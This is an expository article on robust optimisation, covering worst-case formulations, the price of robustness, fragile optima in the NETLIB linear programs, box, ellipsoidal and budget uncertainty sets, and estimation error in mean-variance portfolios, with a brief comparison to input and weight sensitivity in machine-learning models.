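# Optimality and robustness: what protection against the worst case costs, and whether better-fitted models are less sensitive to perturbation

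## The optimum, the worst case and two kinds of sensitivity

Robust optimisation is a branch of applied mathematics for people who must make a decision before they know all the relevant numbers. A factory planner does not know next month's demand, and an engineer knows the strength of a steel bar only to within a few per cent. The usual practice is to replace each unknown number with a best estimate and solve the problem as if the estimates were exact. Robust optimisation instead finds the decision that gives the best result when the numbers turn out as badly as they can within stated limits. This decision usually gives up some performance in the expected case.

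Machine-learning models are also products of optimisation, since training adjusts them to fit examples closely. A related question is whether a closer fit makes a model more or less sensitive to small changes in its inputs or its parameters. The two subjects share much of their mathematics, and it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

### The nominal problem and its robust counterpart

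Let x be the decision, u the uncertain numbers, and f(x, u) the cost of choosing x when the numbers turn out to be u. The *nominal problem* sets every uncertain number to its expected or estimated value, u₀, and asks for the x that makes f(x, u₀) smallest. The *uncertainty set* U contains all the values of u against which the decision must hold, normally u₀ and some region around it. The *robust counterpart* is then the problem

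min over x of max over u in U of f(x, u).

The decision comes first, and the inner maximum finds the worst u for that particular decision, so two decisions can have different worst cases.

Most practical problems also have constraints, such as a budget or a storage limit. In the robust counterpart, a decision is feasible (permissible) only if it satisfies every constraint for every u in U. The formula above covers this case if one sets the cost to infinity wherever a constraint fails. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011), in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, instead move an uncertain cost into the constraints by introducing an extra variable t and minimising t subject to f(x, u) ≤ t for all u in U.

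*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) bases this formulation on three assumptions. The decision maker must fix x before knowing the true data, is responsible for the outcome only when the data lie in U, and cannot tolerate any constraint violation in that case. A robust solution therefore has no guarantee outside U, and the choice of U matters a good deal.

The idea of judging a decision by its worst outcome goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, although the bare principle is older. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considered problems such as whether to accept a batch of manufactured goods after inspecting only a sample, when nobody knows the true share of defective items. He showed that one can treat such a problem as a two-person game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. One of his solutions was to minimise the maximum risk. The history-of-mathematics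 site of the University of St Andrews records a difference of opinion over how far Wald drew on John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games for this work. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, traces the bare principle to the eighteenth century, when Johann Heinrich Lambert proposed minimising the largest error in land surveys and admitted that he had no general method for it.

For payoffs, where larger is better, Wald's rule becomes "maximin", which means choosing the alternative whose worst payoff is highest. Sniedovich illustrates it with three alternatives and five scenarios.

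| Alternative | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The rule selects A. Someone who thought the five scenarios equally likely would prefer C, which averages 6.2 against 5.6 for A. C loses under maximin because of a single entry, the 3 in the third scenario; if that entry were 5, C would win. This dependence on one bad entry is the standard complaint against the rule, and Sniedovich notes that experts still disagree about how to handle even a table this small.

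The main alternative is stochastic optimisation, which treats the uncertain numbers as random and typically requires the constraints to hold with high probability. Ben-Tal and colleagues accept that it seems less conservative, provided that the data really are random, that someone can identify their distribution, and that the decision maker is content with a probabilistic guarantee. They doubt the last condition for decisions that people make only once. A regular lottery player can rely on the law of large numbers over hundreds of draws, but a saver goes through retirement only once, with one pension fund. They add that engineers routinely thicken the bars of a bridge by 30 to 50% to cover what their models leave out, and that enlarging U does the same thing directly. However, the robust counterpart is not always easier to compute. Bertsimas and colleagues note that it is in general intractable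 for an arbitrary convex problem, even though convex problems are normally tractable. Much of the research in the field therefore consists of finding combinations of problem and uncertainty set that can be solved in practice.

### The price of robustness

Call the nominal optimum n and the robust optimum r, and suppose that U contains u₀, so that r is also feasible on the nominal data. Two inequalities follow directly from the definitions:

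f(n, u₀) ≤ f(r, u₀), because n has the lowest cost on the nominal data;

max over u in U of f(r, u) ≤ max over u in U of f(n, u), because r has the lowest worst-case cost.

The first line shows that the robust solution is never better than the nominal optimum on the nominal data. The *price of robustness* is the difference between the two sides, f(r, u₀) − f(n, u₀), which is zero when the robust solution is also a nominal optimum and positive otherwise. The second line shows the benefit of the robust solution, a lower cost in the worst case.

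A one-variable example shows that the price depends on the shape of the uncertainty set as well as its size. Let x be a forecast of some quantity u, let the cost be the squared error (x − u)², and let the estimate of u be u₀ = 0. The nominal optimum is x = 0. If U runs from −1 to 1, the forecast with the smallest worst-case cost is the midpoint, which is also 0, so the price is zero. If U runs from −1 to 3, the robust forecast is the new midpoint, 1. Its worst-case cost is 4, compared with 9 for the nominal forecast, and its price is 1, the cost it incurs when u equals the estimate. If U is widened further, to run from −3 to 3, the robust forecast and the price both return to 0, although the worst-case cost rises to 9. Enlarging the uncertainty set can never reduce the worst-case cost, but it can reduce the price, except in the common case where only the constraints are uncertain. In that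 case a larger set can only remove feasible decisions, so the price stays the same or goes up.

### Why some optima are fragile and others stable

How much an optimum suffers from a small error depends on what holds it in place. Suppose first that the cost is smooth and that the minimum x* lies in the interior of the feasible region, away from every constraint. If the decision is off by a small vector δ, Taylor's theorem gives

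f(x* + δ) ≈ f(x*) + ∇f(x*)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here ∇f is the gradient, the slope in each coordinate, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature. At an interior minimum the gradient is zero, since otherwise a small step downhill would lower f. The middle term therefore vanishes, and the error raises f by only ½ δᵀHδ. This increase is second-order, so halving the error divides it by four.

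The loss 10 + 2(x − 3)² has its minimum at x = 3. An error of 0.1 there raises the loss from 10 to 10.02, and an error of 0.01 raises it by only 0.0002. At x = 4, where the slope is 4, an error of 0.1 away from the minimum adds 0.42, which is 21 times as much.

A second-order increase in loss can still be large, because the curvature multiplies the squared error. If the curvature is 2 in one direction and 2,000 in another, an error of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 in the first direction and by 10 in the second. An error of fixed length ε raises the loss most in the direction of largest curvature, where the increase is ½λε² and λ is the largest eigenvalue of H.

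Many optima lie instead on the boundary of the feasible region. In a linear program, where the cost and all the constraints are linear, the cost falls at a constant rate until constraints prevent any further movement. A constraint that holds with equality at the optimum is *active*, and it has no slack to absorb an error.

In a small example from Ben-Tal and colleagues, a company with a budget of $100,000 makes drugs from an active agent, which it extracts from two raw materials. A kilogram of the first costs $100 and contains 0.01 g of the agent; a kilogram of the second costs $199.90 and contains 0.02 g. The second is slightly cheaper per gram of agent, at $9,995 against $10,000, so the nominal optimum is to buy only the second. The company buys 438.8 kg, makes 17,552 packs of one drug and earns $8,820. This plan uses the whole budget and all of the agent.

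The agent content can now vary by 0.5% in the first material and 2% in the second. If the second material contains 2% less agent than expected, there is too little for 17,552 packs, and the plan is infeasible. The company can cut output by 2%, but the authors calculate that its profit then falls by 21%, to $6,929. Profit falls by a much larger percentage than output because sales income is about twelve times the profit.

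The robust optimum buys only the first material, which costs slightly more per gram of agent but has a less variable agent content. It earns a profit of $8,295 even when the agent content is at its lowest. The price of robustness is $525, or 5.954% of the nominal profit. In the bad case, the company is about $1,366 better off than if it had followed the nominal plan and cut output. The robust plan differs greatly from the nominal one, since it replaces one supplier's product entirely with another's.

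Suppose the constraint aᵀx ≤ b is active, so that aᵀx = b. An error Δa in the coefficients changes the left-hand side by Δaᵀx, which is proportional to the error rather than to its square, as in the smooth case. If that change is positive, the decision breaks the constraint, however small the error. The same reasoning covers mistakes in carrying out a decision. Ben-Tal and colleagues observe that delivering 1% too much of an ingredient has the same effect on a constraint as delivering the right amount with a coefficient 1% too large, so a single uncertainty set can represent both kinds of error.

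### Learned models as solutions of an optimisation problem

A machine-learning model is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called *weights*, and a large language model has billions of them. From here on, w stands for the weights and x for the input, as is usual in machine learning.

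The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on an example, and the training loss L(w) is its average over the training examples. Training is the attempt to find weights that make L(w) small. It begins from random weights and proceeds in steps, each of which computes the gradient of the loss, usually on a small batch of examples, and moves the weights a short distance downhill:

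new w = old w − η ∇L(w).

The *learning rate* η sets the size of the step. *Training error* is the model's error on the examples used for training, and *test error* is its error on examples held back from training. A model with enough weights can have a training error close to zero and still have a high test error.

Ordinary training thus resembles a nominal problem in which the weights are the decision and the training examples, exactly as recorded, are the data. In a robust counterpart, the weights must give a low loss under the worst small change to each input. Adversarial training tries to solve this problem approximately. The second-order argument also applies, but only to the weights. At a smooth minimum of the training loss, a small error δ in the weights w raises the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ, because the slope with respect to the weights is zero there. Training doesn't require the slope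 with respect to the inputs to be zero, so even at the exact minimum, a model's output may change sharply when an image is slightly altered.

### Input sensitivity and parameter sensitivity

*Input sensitivity* is how much a model's output, loss or decision changes when its input changes slightly. The simplest measure is the input gradient, the slope of the output or the loss with respect to each component of the input. It takes little computation, but it describes the function only very close to one input, and a function can be flat at a point and steep a short distance away.

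The *Lipschitz constant* is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs:

the maximum over x ≠ x′ of |g(x) − g(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖,

where g is the model's output. It yields guarantees. If g is the score by which the correct label leads its nearest rival, the Lipschitz constant is 4 and the lead is 2, then no change to the input shorter than 0.5 can alter the decision. As a maximum over every possible input, however, the constant can be far larger than the slope at the inputs that the model meets in practice.

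For classifiers, researchers often measure decisions directly. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test examples that the model classifies correctly, and *robust accuracy* is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation found within a stated size. Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly, and a search finds small alterations that make it mislabel 400 of those 950. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 55%. A weak search misses harmful perturbations and makes the model look more robust than it is. Robust accuracy also depends on how well the model classifies unaltered examples, so judging sensitivity requires both figures. A classifier that gives every image the same label is insensitive to its input, but its robust accuracy is as poor as its clean accuracy.

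*Parameter sensitivity* is how much a model's loss changes when its weights change slightly. It matters when someone modifies a trained model, for instance by rounding the weights to save memory or by training it further on a new task. The usual measure is *sharpness*, the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, normally taken as the largest eigenvalue λ of the Hessian. One can also add random noise to the weights and record how much the loss rises.

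These two measures can differ widely, because sharpness concerns the worst direction and noise sensitivity averages over all directions. Near a minimum, a random perturbation of length ε raises the loss on average by ½ε² times the mean of the Hessian's eigenvalues. For example, a model with 1,000 weights might have a Hessian with one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.01. A perturbation of length 0.1 would then raise the loss by 0.5 in the worst direction but by about 0.00055 on average in a random direction, so whether the model is "sensitive to its weights" depends on the kind of perturbation.

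Parameter sensitivity does not determine input sensitivity either. Suppose a model with two weights and output w₁w₂x is trained on the single example x = 1 with target 1, with half the squared error as the loss. Any pair of weights whose product is 1 fits the example perfectly. All such pairs give the same function, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so they are equally sensitive to the input. But the sharpness at these minima is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 when both weights are 1 and 100.01 when they are 10 and 0.1.

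### Two separate questions

The first question about optimality and robustness is whether the best robust solution differs from the best nominal one and, if so, how much nominal performance it gives up. The second is whether a model becomes more or less sensitive as training lowers its loss. This is closer to sensitivity analysis in optimisation, which, as Bertsimas and colleagues describe it, starts from an optimal solution and measures how its objective value responds to small changes in the data. Robust optimisation instead takes possible changes into account when choosing the solution.

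A model with a single weight w can show that answering one question does not answer the other. Let the nominal loss be (w − 1)², so that ordinary training ends at w = 1. Let a perturbation u between 0 and 1 add u·S(w) to the loss, where S(w) is the sensitivity at w. When S(w) is positive, the worst case is u = 1, so the robust optimum minimises (w − 1)² + S(w).

| Sensitivity S(w) | Path of training | Sensitivity along the path | Robust optimum | Price of robustness |
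|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | from 0 to 1 | rises from 0 to 1 | w = ½ | 0.25 |
| w² | from 3 to 1 | falls from 9 to 1 | w = ½ | 0.25 |
| (w − 1)² | from 0 to 1 | falls from 1 to 0 | w = 1 | 0 |
| 1 − ½(w − 1)² | from 0 to 1 | rises from ½ to 1 | w = 1 | 0 |

All four combinations occur. The first two rows describe the same problem with the same two optima and differ only in where training starts. In the second row, sensitivity falls from 9 to 1 during training, but the more robust solution is at ½, beyond the point where training stops. A researcher who watched sensitivity fall might conclude that a better fit brings robustness, and would miss that solution.

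The two questions are partly linked. At w = 1 the nominal loss is flat, so a small step away raises it by only a second-order amount. If the sensitivity S has a nonzero slope there, the same step changes S by a first-order amount. With S(w) = w², moving from 1 to 0.9 adds 0.01 to the nominal loss and lowers the sensitivity from 1 to 0.81. For smooth losses of this kind, the robust optimum therefore differs from the nominal optimum whenever sensitivity has a nonzero slope at the nominal optimum. If sensitivity is still rising at a steady rate as training reaches the minimum, stopping slightly earlier would improve the worst case. If it is still falling at a steady rate, improving the worst case would require moving past the minimum, which ordinary training does not do.

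## Linear programs with uncertain coefficients

In the textbook example, the drug company's plan failed because of a small error in one coefficient of a linear program. NETLIB, a public library of linear programs that researchers use to test solvers, gives a better idea of how often this happens in practice.

### Fragile optima in the NETLIB library

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) took 90 problems from the NETLIB library, solved each in the ordinary way, and checked whether the solution still satisfied the constraints after small changes to the coefficients. NETLIB does not record which coefficients are exact and which are measurements, so they needed a rule. As Ben-Tal and colleagues explain in a 2002 survey, they treated a coefficient as exact if it belonged to an equality constraint or was a simple fraction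 with a denominator of at most 100. They treated all others, such as −8.598819, as uncertain, because such numbers probably describe a technological process and are unlikely to be known to more than three or four digits. The exemption for equality constraints was hard to avoid, because a fixed decision can satisfy an equation for every value of an uncertain coefficient only if it sets the corresponding variable to zero.

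With random changes of only 0.01% in the uncertain coefficients, 13 of the 90 nominal solutions violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. According to the book by Ben-Tal and colleagues, the violation exceeded 100% in six of these 13 problems and reached 210,000% in one of them, PILOT4.

PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. The book prints one constraint in full, with the nominal solution, and it illustrates how such large violations arise. The constraint requires a weighted sum of 28 variables to be at least 23.387. Only eight of these variables are nonzero at the nominal optimum. One has an exact coefficient of 1 and contributes 104,958. The other seven have uncertain coefficients and together contribute −104,935. The constraint holds with equality only because these two large amounts almost cancel. If each uncertain coefficient is wrong by 0.1%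 in the unfavourable direction, the sum falls by 104.9, which is about 450% of the right-hand side. (The 2002 survey gives the same 450% for errors of 0.01%, but this must be a misprint, since such errors would give 45%.) Random errors are nearly as harmful. When the authors drew each error uniformly from ±0.1%, the solution violated this constraint half of the time, and by more than 150% with probability 0.18.

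An engineering example in the survey has the same weakness. A linear program sets the amplification of each of an antenna's 40 concentric rings. The antenna's response must stay between 0.9 and 1 in the desired directions, and the program minimises the largest response in the unwanted directions, known as the sidelobe level. The nominal design has a sidelobe level of 0.018, but when Ben-Tal and colleagues simulated 100 antennas with random errors of up to 0.1% in the amplifications, the sidelobe levels ranged from 97 to 536. Errors that small can produce a response of 97 only if the rings' contributions, ignoring their signs, add up to at least 97,000, so this design too depends on large terms cancelling almost exactly.

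When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski required solutions to the NETLIB problems to withstand errors of 0.1%, the objective never worsened by more than 1%. Every problem therefore had a solution almost as good as the nominal optimum that did not rely on such delicate cancellation, but the solver did not favour it because robustness was not part of the nominal problem. The loss depends on the size of the errors. With errors of 1%, the nominal solutions severely violated constraints in 27 of the 90 problems, and some robust solutions were up to 10% worse than the nominal ones. For the antenna, the best robust designs had sidelobe levels of 0.065 and 0.110, depending on the uncertainty set. These are roughly four and six times the nominal level, but nobody could build an antenna accurately enough to achieve that level.

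### Box and ellipsoidal uncertainty

Consider a single constraint, Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b, with n uncertain coefficients. Write each of these as aⱼ = āⱼ + dⱼζⱼ, where āⱼ is the nominal value, dⱼ is the largest deviation expected, and ζⱼ is an unknown number that measures the actual deviation as a fraction of dⱼ. The robust constraint is then

Σ āⱼxⱼ + M(x) ≤ b,

where the safety margin M(x) is the largest value that Σ dⱼζⱼxⱼ can take for any ζ in the uncertainty set. The choice of set affects the problem only through M. In what follows, tⱼ = dⱼ|xⱼ| is the most that an error in coefficient j can add to the left-hand side if ζⱼ stays between −1 and 1.

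The oldest choice is the box, which goes back to a 1973 paper by A. L. Soyster. Every ζⱼ may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, independently of the others, so the worst case has all the coefficients at their most harmful values at once:

M = Σ tⱼ.

To remove the absolute values from this formula, one introduces a variable yⱼ for each xⱼ, adds the constraints −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ, and replaces tⱼ with dⱼyⱼ. The robust counterpart is then another linear program, slightly larger than the original.

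The box gives complete protection as long as each coefficient stays within its interval. If the errors are independent, however, a constraint with 200 uncertain coefficients will almost never have all of them at their worst values together, and the margin is much larger than it needs to be. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore proposed an ellipsoid, which limits the errors jointly through Σ ζⱼ² ≤ Ω². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the margin becomes

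M = Ω √(Σ tⱼ²).

The parameter Ω sets the level of protection. The square root makes the counterpart a conic quadratic program rather than a linear one. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski point out in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* that it is still computationally tractable.

The advantage of the ellipsoid is a guarantee that does not depend on the number of coefficients. Suppose that the ζⱼ are independent, symmetrically distributed around zero and never larger than 1 in absolute value. The constraint can fail only if the total error S = Σ dⱼζⱼxⱼ exceeds M. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality gives

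P(S > M) ≤ e^(−λM) · E[e^(λS)].

Because the errors are independent, the expectation is a product with one factor for each coefficient. Symmetry and the limit of 1 ensure that each factor is at most cosh(λtⱼ), which in turn is at most exp(λ²tⱼ²/2). The probability of failure is therefore no more than exp(½λ² Σ tⱼ² − λM). Choosing λ = Ω/√(Σ tⱼ²) reduces this to

P(constraint fails) ≤ exp(−Ω²/2).

An Ω of 3.03 limits the probability of failure to 1%, and an Ω of 5.26 limits it to one in a million. Nemirovski's *Lectures on Modern Convex Optimization* gives the weaker bound exp(−Ω²/4) for errors that average zero but are not symmetric.

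The ellipsoid requires a smaller margin than the box only if there are enough coefficients. If all n terms have the same size t, the margin is nt for the box and Ω√n·t for the ellipsoid. With n = 200 and Ω = 3.03, these margins are 200t and about 43t. At the same Ω, they are almost equal for n = 9, and with fewer coefficients the ellipsoid requires a larger margin than the box, even though it offers only a probabilistic guarantee. Nemirovski shows that the ellipsoid's margin is at least as large as the box's whenever Ω ≥ √n, whatever the sizes of the terms. He therefore uses the intersection of the two sets, which never requires a larger margin than either set alone and keeps the bound exp(−Ω²/2) for symmetric errors.

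The antenna has 40 uncertain terms, enough for the ellipsoid to improve on the box. With both designs allowing for errors of 0.1%, the ellipsoidal design has a sidelobe level of 0.065 and the box design 0.110. Both also tolerated errors of 2%, 20 times as large. With these larger errors, the ellipsoidal design's sidelobe level never exceeded 0.072 in the 100 simulated antennas, and its response in the desired directions broke the limits by at most 0.009.

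These probabilities depend on the errors being independent. If one badly calibrated instrument supplied all the coefficients, they could easily all err in the same direction, and the box would be the safer choice. Ben-Tal and colleagues recommend the ellipsoid only where there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and very large ones are rare. The bound also applies to only one constraint at a time. In a program with 400 constraints, knowing that each has a 1% chance of failure is very little help in estimating the chance that all of them hold.

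### A budget of uncertainty

In 2004, Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a third set, which accounts for the low probability of simultaneous errors and still leads to a linear program. Each ζⱼ lies between −1 and 1, as in the box, but the absolute values may sum to at most a budget Γ. When Γ is a whole number, the worst case puts Γ coefficients at their most harmful values and leaves the others at their nominal values, so the margin M is the sum of the Γ largest tⱼ. With Γ = 0 the constraint has no protection, and with Γ = n the set is the box.

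The largest tⱼ depend on the decision x, so one cannot write the margin down in advance as a linear expression. Linear-programming duality solves this problem. For a fixed x, the margin is the optimal value of a small linear program in which sⱼ stands for the absolute value of ζⱼ:

maximise Σ tⱼsⱼ subject to Σ sⱼ ≤ Γ and 0 ≤ sⱼ ≤ 1.

Its dual has a variable z for the budget and a variable pⱼ for each upper limit of 1:

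minimise Γz + Σ pⱼ subject to z + pⱼ ≥ tⱼ, z ≥ 0 and pⱼ ≥ 0.

No feasible choice of z and p can give a value below the margin, because

Σ tⱼsⱼ ≤ Σ (z + pⱼ)sⱼ ≤ Γz + Σ pⱼ.

The dual value equals the margin when z is the Γ-th largest tⱼ and each pⱼ is the amount by which tⱼ exceeds z, or zero if it does not. For example, if the tⱼ are 5, 3, 2 and 1 and Γ is 2, then z is 3 and the only nonzero pⱼ is 5 − 3 = 2. The dual value is 2·3 + 2 = 8, and the margin is 5 + 3 = 8.

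The robust constraint requires the nominal sum plus this minimum to be no more than b. That is true exactly when at least one feasible pair (z, p) keeps the total within b, so there is no need to carry out the minimisation separately. The solver can choose z and p along with x, and the robust constraint becomes

Σ āⱼxⱼ + Γz + Σ pⱼ ≤ b,
z + pⱼ ≥ dⱼyⱼ,
−yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ,
z ≥ 0, pⱼ ≥ 0.

All of these are linear. The method also works when some variables must be whole numbers, since the duality argument treats x as fixed. More generally, Ben-Tal and colleagues prove by duality that an uncertain linear program can be rewritten as another linear program whenever the uncertainty set is bounded and defined by linear inequalities. The size of the new program grows polynomially with the size of the set's description.

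If no more than Γ coefficients change, and each stays within its interval, the solution is certain to be feasible. If more of them change, it may still be feasible, and one can bound the probability that it is not. Take xⱼ ≥ 0 for simplicity, call the Γ coefficients with the largest tⱼ the protected ones, and let r be the smallest tⱼ among them. The constraint can fail only if the unprotected terms tⱼζⱼ add up to more than the sum of tⱼ(1 − ζⱼ) over the protected coefficients. That sum is at least r times the sum of (1 − ζⱼ) over the same coefficients. Dividing by r and rearranging, a failure requires

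Σ wⱼζⱼ > Γ,

where wⱼ is 1 for a protected coefficient and tⱼ/r, which is at most 1, for any other. The argument used for the ellipsoid then gives a probability of at most exp(−Γ²/(2Σwⱼ²)). Since Σwⱼ² cannot exceed n,

P(constraint fails) ≤ exp(−Γ²/2n).

| Uncertainty set | Safety margin M | Robust counterpart | Bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | sum of all tⱼ | linear program | 0 |
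| Ellipsoid | Ω √(Σ tⱼ²) | conic quadratic program | exp(−Ω²/2) |
| Budget | sum of the Γ largest tⱼ | linear program | exp(−Γ²/2n) |

### Why protection is cheap in a knapsack and expensive in PILOT4

Bertsimas and Sim tested the budget on two problems and obtained very different results. One was a knapsack problem, in which the solver chooses from 200 items to maximise their total value without exceeding a weight limit of 4,000. The nominal weights ranged from 20 to 29, and each could be wrong by up to 10%. The best nominal selection was worth 5,592. Full protection, with Γ = 200, reduced the value to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. With Γ = 36.8, the loss was 1.54% and the probability of exceeding the weight limit was at most 0.57%.

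The 0.57% figure comes from a sharper bound than the one derived above, which gives 3.4% for the same Γ. Bertsimas and Sim showed that the sharper bound is close to 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Partial protection loses little value because it reserves little capacity. Full protection must allow for every packed item being 10% too heavy, so the nominal weight of the selection can be at most 4,000/1.1, or about 3,636, which leaves 364 units of capacity unused. The largest possible error in a single weight is 2.9, so with Γ = 36.8 the margin is at most 36.8 times 2.9, or about 107 units. The partly protected selection gives up less than a third as much capacity as the fully protected one and loses less than a third as much value.

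The other test was PILOT4, with errors of up to 2% in the uncertain coefficients. Full protection worsened the objective by 7.1%. Reducing the protection until each constraint could fail with a probability of up to 2.3% only lowered the loss to 6.9%. Even with a bound of 50%, which is hardly any protection, the loss was 3.7%. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found a loss of under 1% on the same problem, but their errors were 20 times smaller.

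Bertsimas and Sim attributed the difference to the number of uncertain coefficients per constraint. The knapsack has 200 in its only constraint, whereas no constraint in PILOT4 has more than 29. Random errors partly cancel, so the total error in a sum of n similar terms typically grows like √n, while the worst case grows like n. A smaller share of the coefficients therefore needs protection as n increases. The table applies the bound exp(−Γ²/2n) to a failure probability of 1%.

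| Uncertain coefficients (n) | Γ required | Share of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 (full protection) | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 96% |
| 29 | 16.3 | 56% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 21% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 7% |

A share of 56% also understates the loss in objective value for a constraint with 29 coefficients, because the budget always covers the largest terms. The PILOT4 constraint discussed earlier is an extreme case. It has 27 uncertain coefficients, and the bound requires a Γ of almost 16, but only seven of the coefficients multiply a nonzero variable at the nominal optimum. Any Γ of 7 or more therefore gives the same margin as the box. With errors of 0.1%, the largest of the seven terms contributes 53.7 of the total margin of 104.9, and the largest three contribute 88.5. An ellipsoid would not reduce the loss, since its margin already equals that of the box when Ω is 1.73, where the bound on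 the probability of failure is still 22%. The variables take different values at the robust optimum, so these figures are only a guide to the loss there, but they show how little the margin differs between weak and full protection.

### Is robust optimisation too conservative?

Critics often object that robust optimisation sacrifices too much ordinary performance to guard against events that will hardly ever happen. The ellipsoidal and budget sets partly address this objection by excluding the least likely combinations of errors. But they help little in a problem such as PILOT4, and the user must still choose Ω or Γ. Bertsimas and colleagues emphasise the freedom this choice gives. A larger set lowers the probability of failure but worsens the objective value, and the user can compute the effect of several sizes before choosing one.

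Dan Iancu and Nikolaos Trichakis found in 2014 that part of the price of robustness can be avoided without weakening protection against the worst case. A robust counterpart often has several optimal solutions, which have the same worst-case cost but may perform quite differently when the worst case does not occur. Suppose the nominal optimum costs 5 on the nominal data, and two other decisions both have the lowest possible worst-case cost, 10, but one costs 9 on the nominal data and the other costs 6. A solver that minimizes only the worst-case cost may return either, so the price of robustness may be 4 or 1.

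Iancu and Trichakis call a robust optimum *Pareto robustly optimal* if no other feasible decision does at least as well for every u in U and strictly better for some u. When the cost is linear in the uncertain data, a second optimisation after solving the robust counterpart finds one. It holds the worst-case cost at its optimal value and minimises the cost at some point û in the interior of U, giving a decision x. Suppose another decision x′ were at least as good as x everywhere in U and better somewhere. The cost of x minus the cost of x′ would then be a linear function of u that is never negative on U and is positive at some point. Such a function is positive throughout the interior, so x′ would be a robust optimum with a lower cost than x at û, which contradicts the choice of x. If the nominal data u₀ lie in the interior of U, choosing û = u₀ also gives the robust optimum with the lowest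 price.

This improvement sacrifices no worst-case protection, but it is not available in every problem. In the knapsack and the robust versions of the NETLIB problems, the uncertainty affects only the constraints, and the objective is known exactly. All the robust optima therefore have the same nominal value, so the 5.5% and 7.1% losses under full protection are unavoidable for those uncertainty sets. Choosing one optimum over another could only leave more slack in some constraints.

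Daniel Long, Melvyn Sim and Minglong Zhou reversed the usual procedure in 2023 with a method they call *robust satisficing*. The user does not specify an uncertainty set. Instead, the user chooses a target cost τ, somewhat above the nominal optimum, and the method looks for the decision whose cost exceeds the target as slowly as possible when the data move away from their estimates. Long, Sim and Zhou formulate this mainly for uncertain probability distributions. For uncertain data u with estimate u₀, it becomes

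minimise k ≥ 0 subject to f(x, u) ≤ τ + k‖u − u₀‖ for all possible u.

Setting u = u₀ shows that the nominal cost cannot exceed τ, so the user, by choosing τ, fixes the largest acceptable price of robustness in advance. The number k resembles a Lipschitz constant, except that it measures changes only from u₀ and counts only cost above the target.

Robust satisficing and an ordinary robust counterpart can give the same solution, as a small example shows. A buyer divides an order between two suppliers, with shares x₁ and x₂ that add up to 1. The estimated unit costs are 1 and 1.2, and both are uncertain. The nominal optimum buys everything from the cheaper supplier, at a cost of 1. For a cost of the form uᵀx, with no limit on how far u may move, the smallest possible k is the length of the vector x, so robust satisficing minimises √(x₁² + x₂²) while keeping the estimated cost within the target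 τ. With τ = 1.05, the buyer orders 75% from the first supplier and 25% from the second, and k falls from 1 to 0.79. An ordinary robust counterpart minimises the estimated cost plus ρ√(x₁² + x₂²), where ρ is the radius of a ball of possible unit costs around the estimates. It gives the same split when ρ = 0.316.

In this example the two methods produce the same set of compromises and differ only in the number the user supplies. A buyer can probably judge more easily whether a 5% higher cost is acceptable than whether 0.316 is the right radius. When the cost depends on the data in a more complicated way, the two methods may produce different sets.

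Robust satisficing also gives a guarantee for every possible u, whereas an ordinary robust solution guarantees nothing outside U. But the guarantee is weaker, since it allows the cost to exceed the target as soon as the data differ from the estimates. This may suit a budget, where a small overspend does little harm. It is less suitable for a bridge, where the engineer needs the constraint to hold for every load within a stated range.

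## Portfolios chosen from estimated returns

The coefficients in the NETLIB problems were probably accurate to three or four digits, but investors' estimates of expected returns are much less accurate. If an asset's annual return has a standard deviation of 20%, the average of ten years of returns has a standard error of 20/√10, or about 6.3 percentage points, while the true expected return may be only 8%. Another difference is that the uncertain numbers are in the objective, so an error leads the investor to choose the wrong portfolio and expect too much from it, but doesn't make the portfolio infeasible.

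### Mean-variance selection

In 1952 Harry Markowitz proposed that investors should weigh a portfolio's expected return against its variance. Let x be the shares of wealth placed in N risky assets, μ their expected returns in excess of the risk-free interest rate, and Σ their covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each asset and the covariance of each pair. The investor maximises

μᵀx − (γ/2) xᵀΣx,

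where γ measures aversion to risk. Setting the gradient to zero gives x = (1/γ)Σ⁻¹μ, and the rest of the wealth earns the risk-free rate. An investor who wants to hold only risky assets divides these weights by their sum.

Nobody knows μ or Σ, so the standard method replaces them with averages from past returns. *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), an early draft of a well-known comparison of portfolio rules, shows how much an estimation error can matter with two assets. Both have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio holds 50% of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's expected return at 9%, the formula gives weights of 635% in the first asset and −535% in the second, where a negative weight means selling borrowed assets (short selling). The investor expects this portfolio to return 14.4%. Its true expected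 return is 8%, like that of any other mixture of the two, and its standard deviation is 25.9%, compared with just under 20% for the equal split.

The extreme weights come from the inverse of Σ. When the two assets move almost together, buying one and short selling the same amount of the other carries hardly any risk, so a small estimated difference in return seems to justify a very large position. The objective's curvature in this direction is 1/199 of its curvature in the direction of buying both assets equally, so a small error in its slope moves the optimum a long way.

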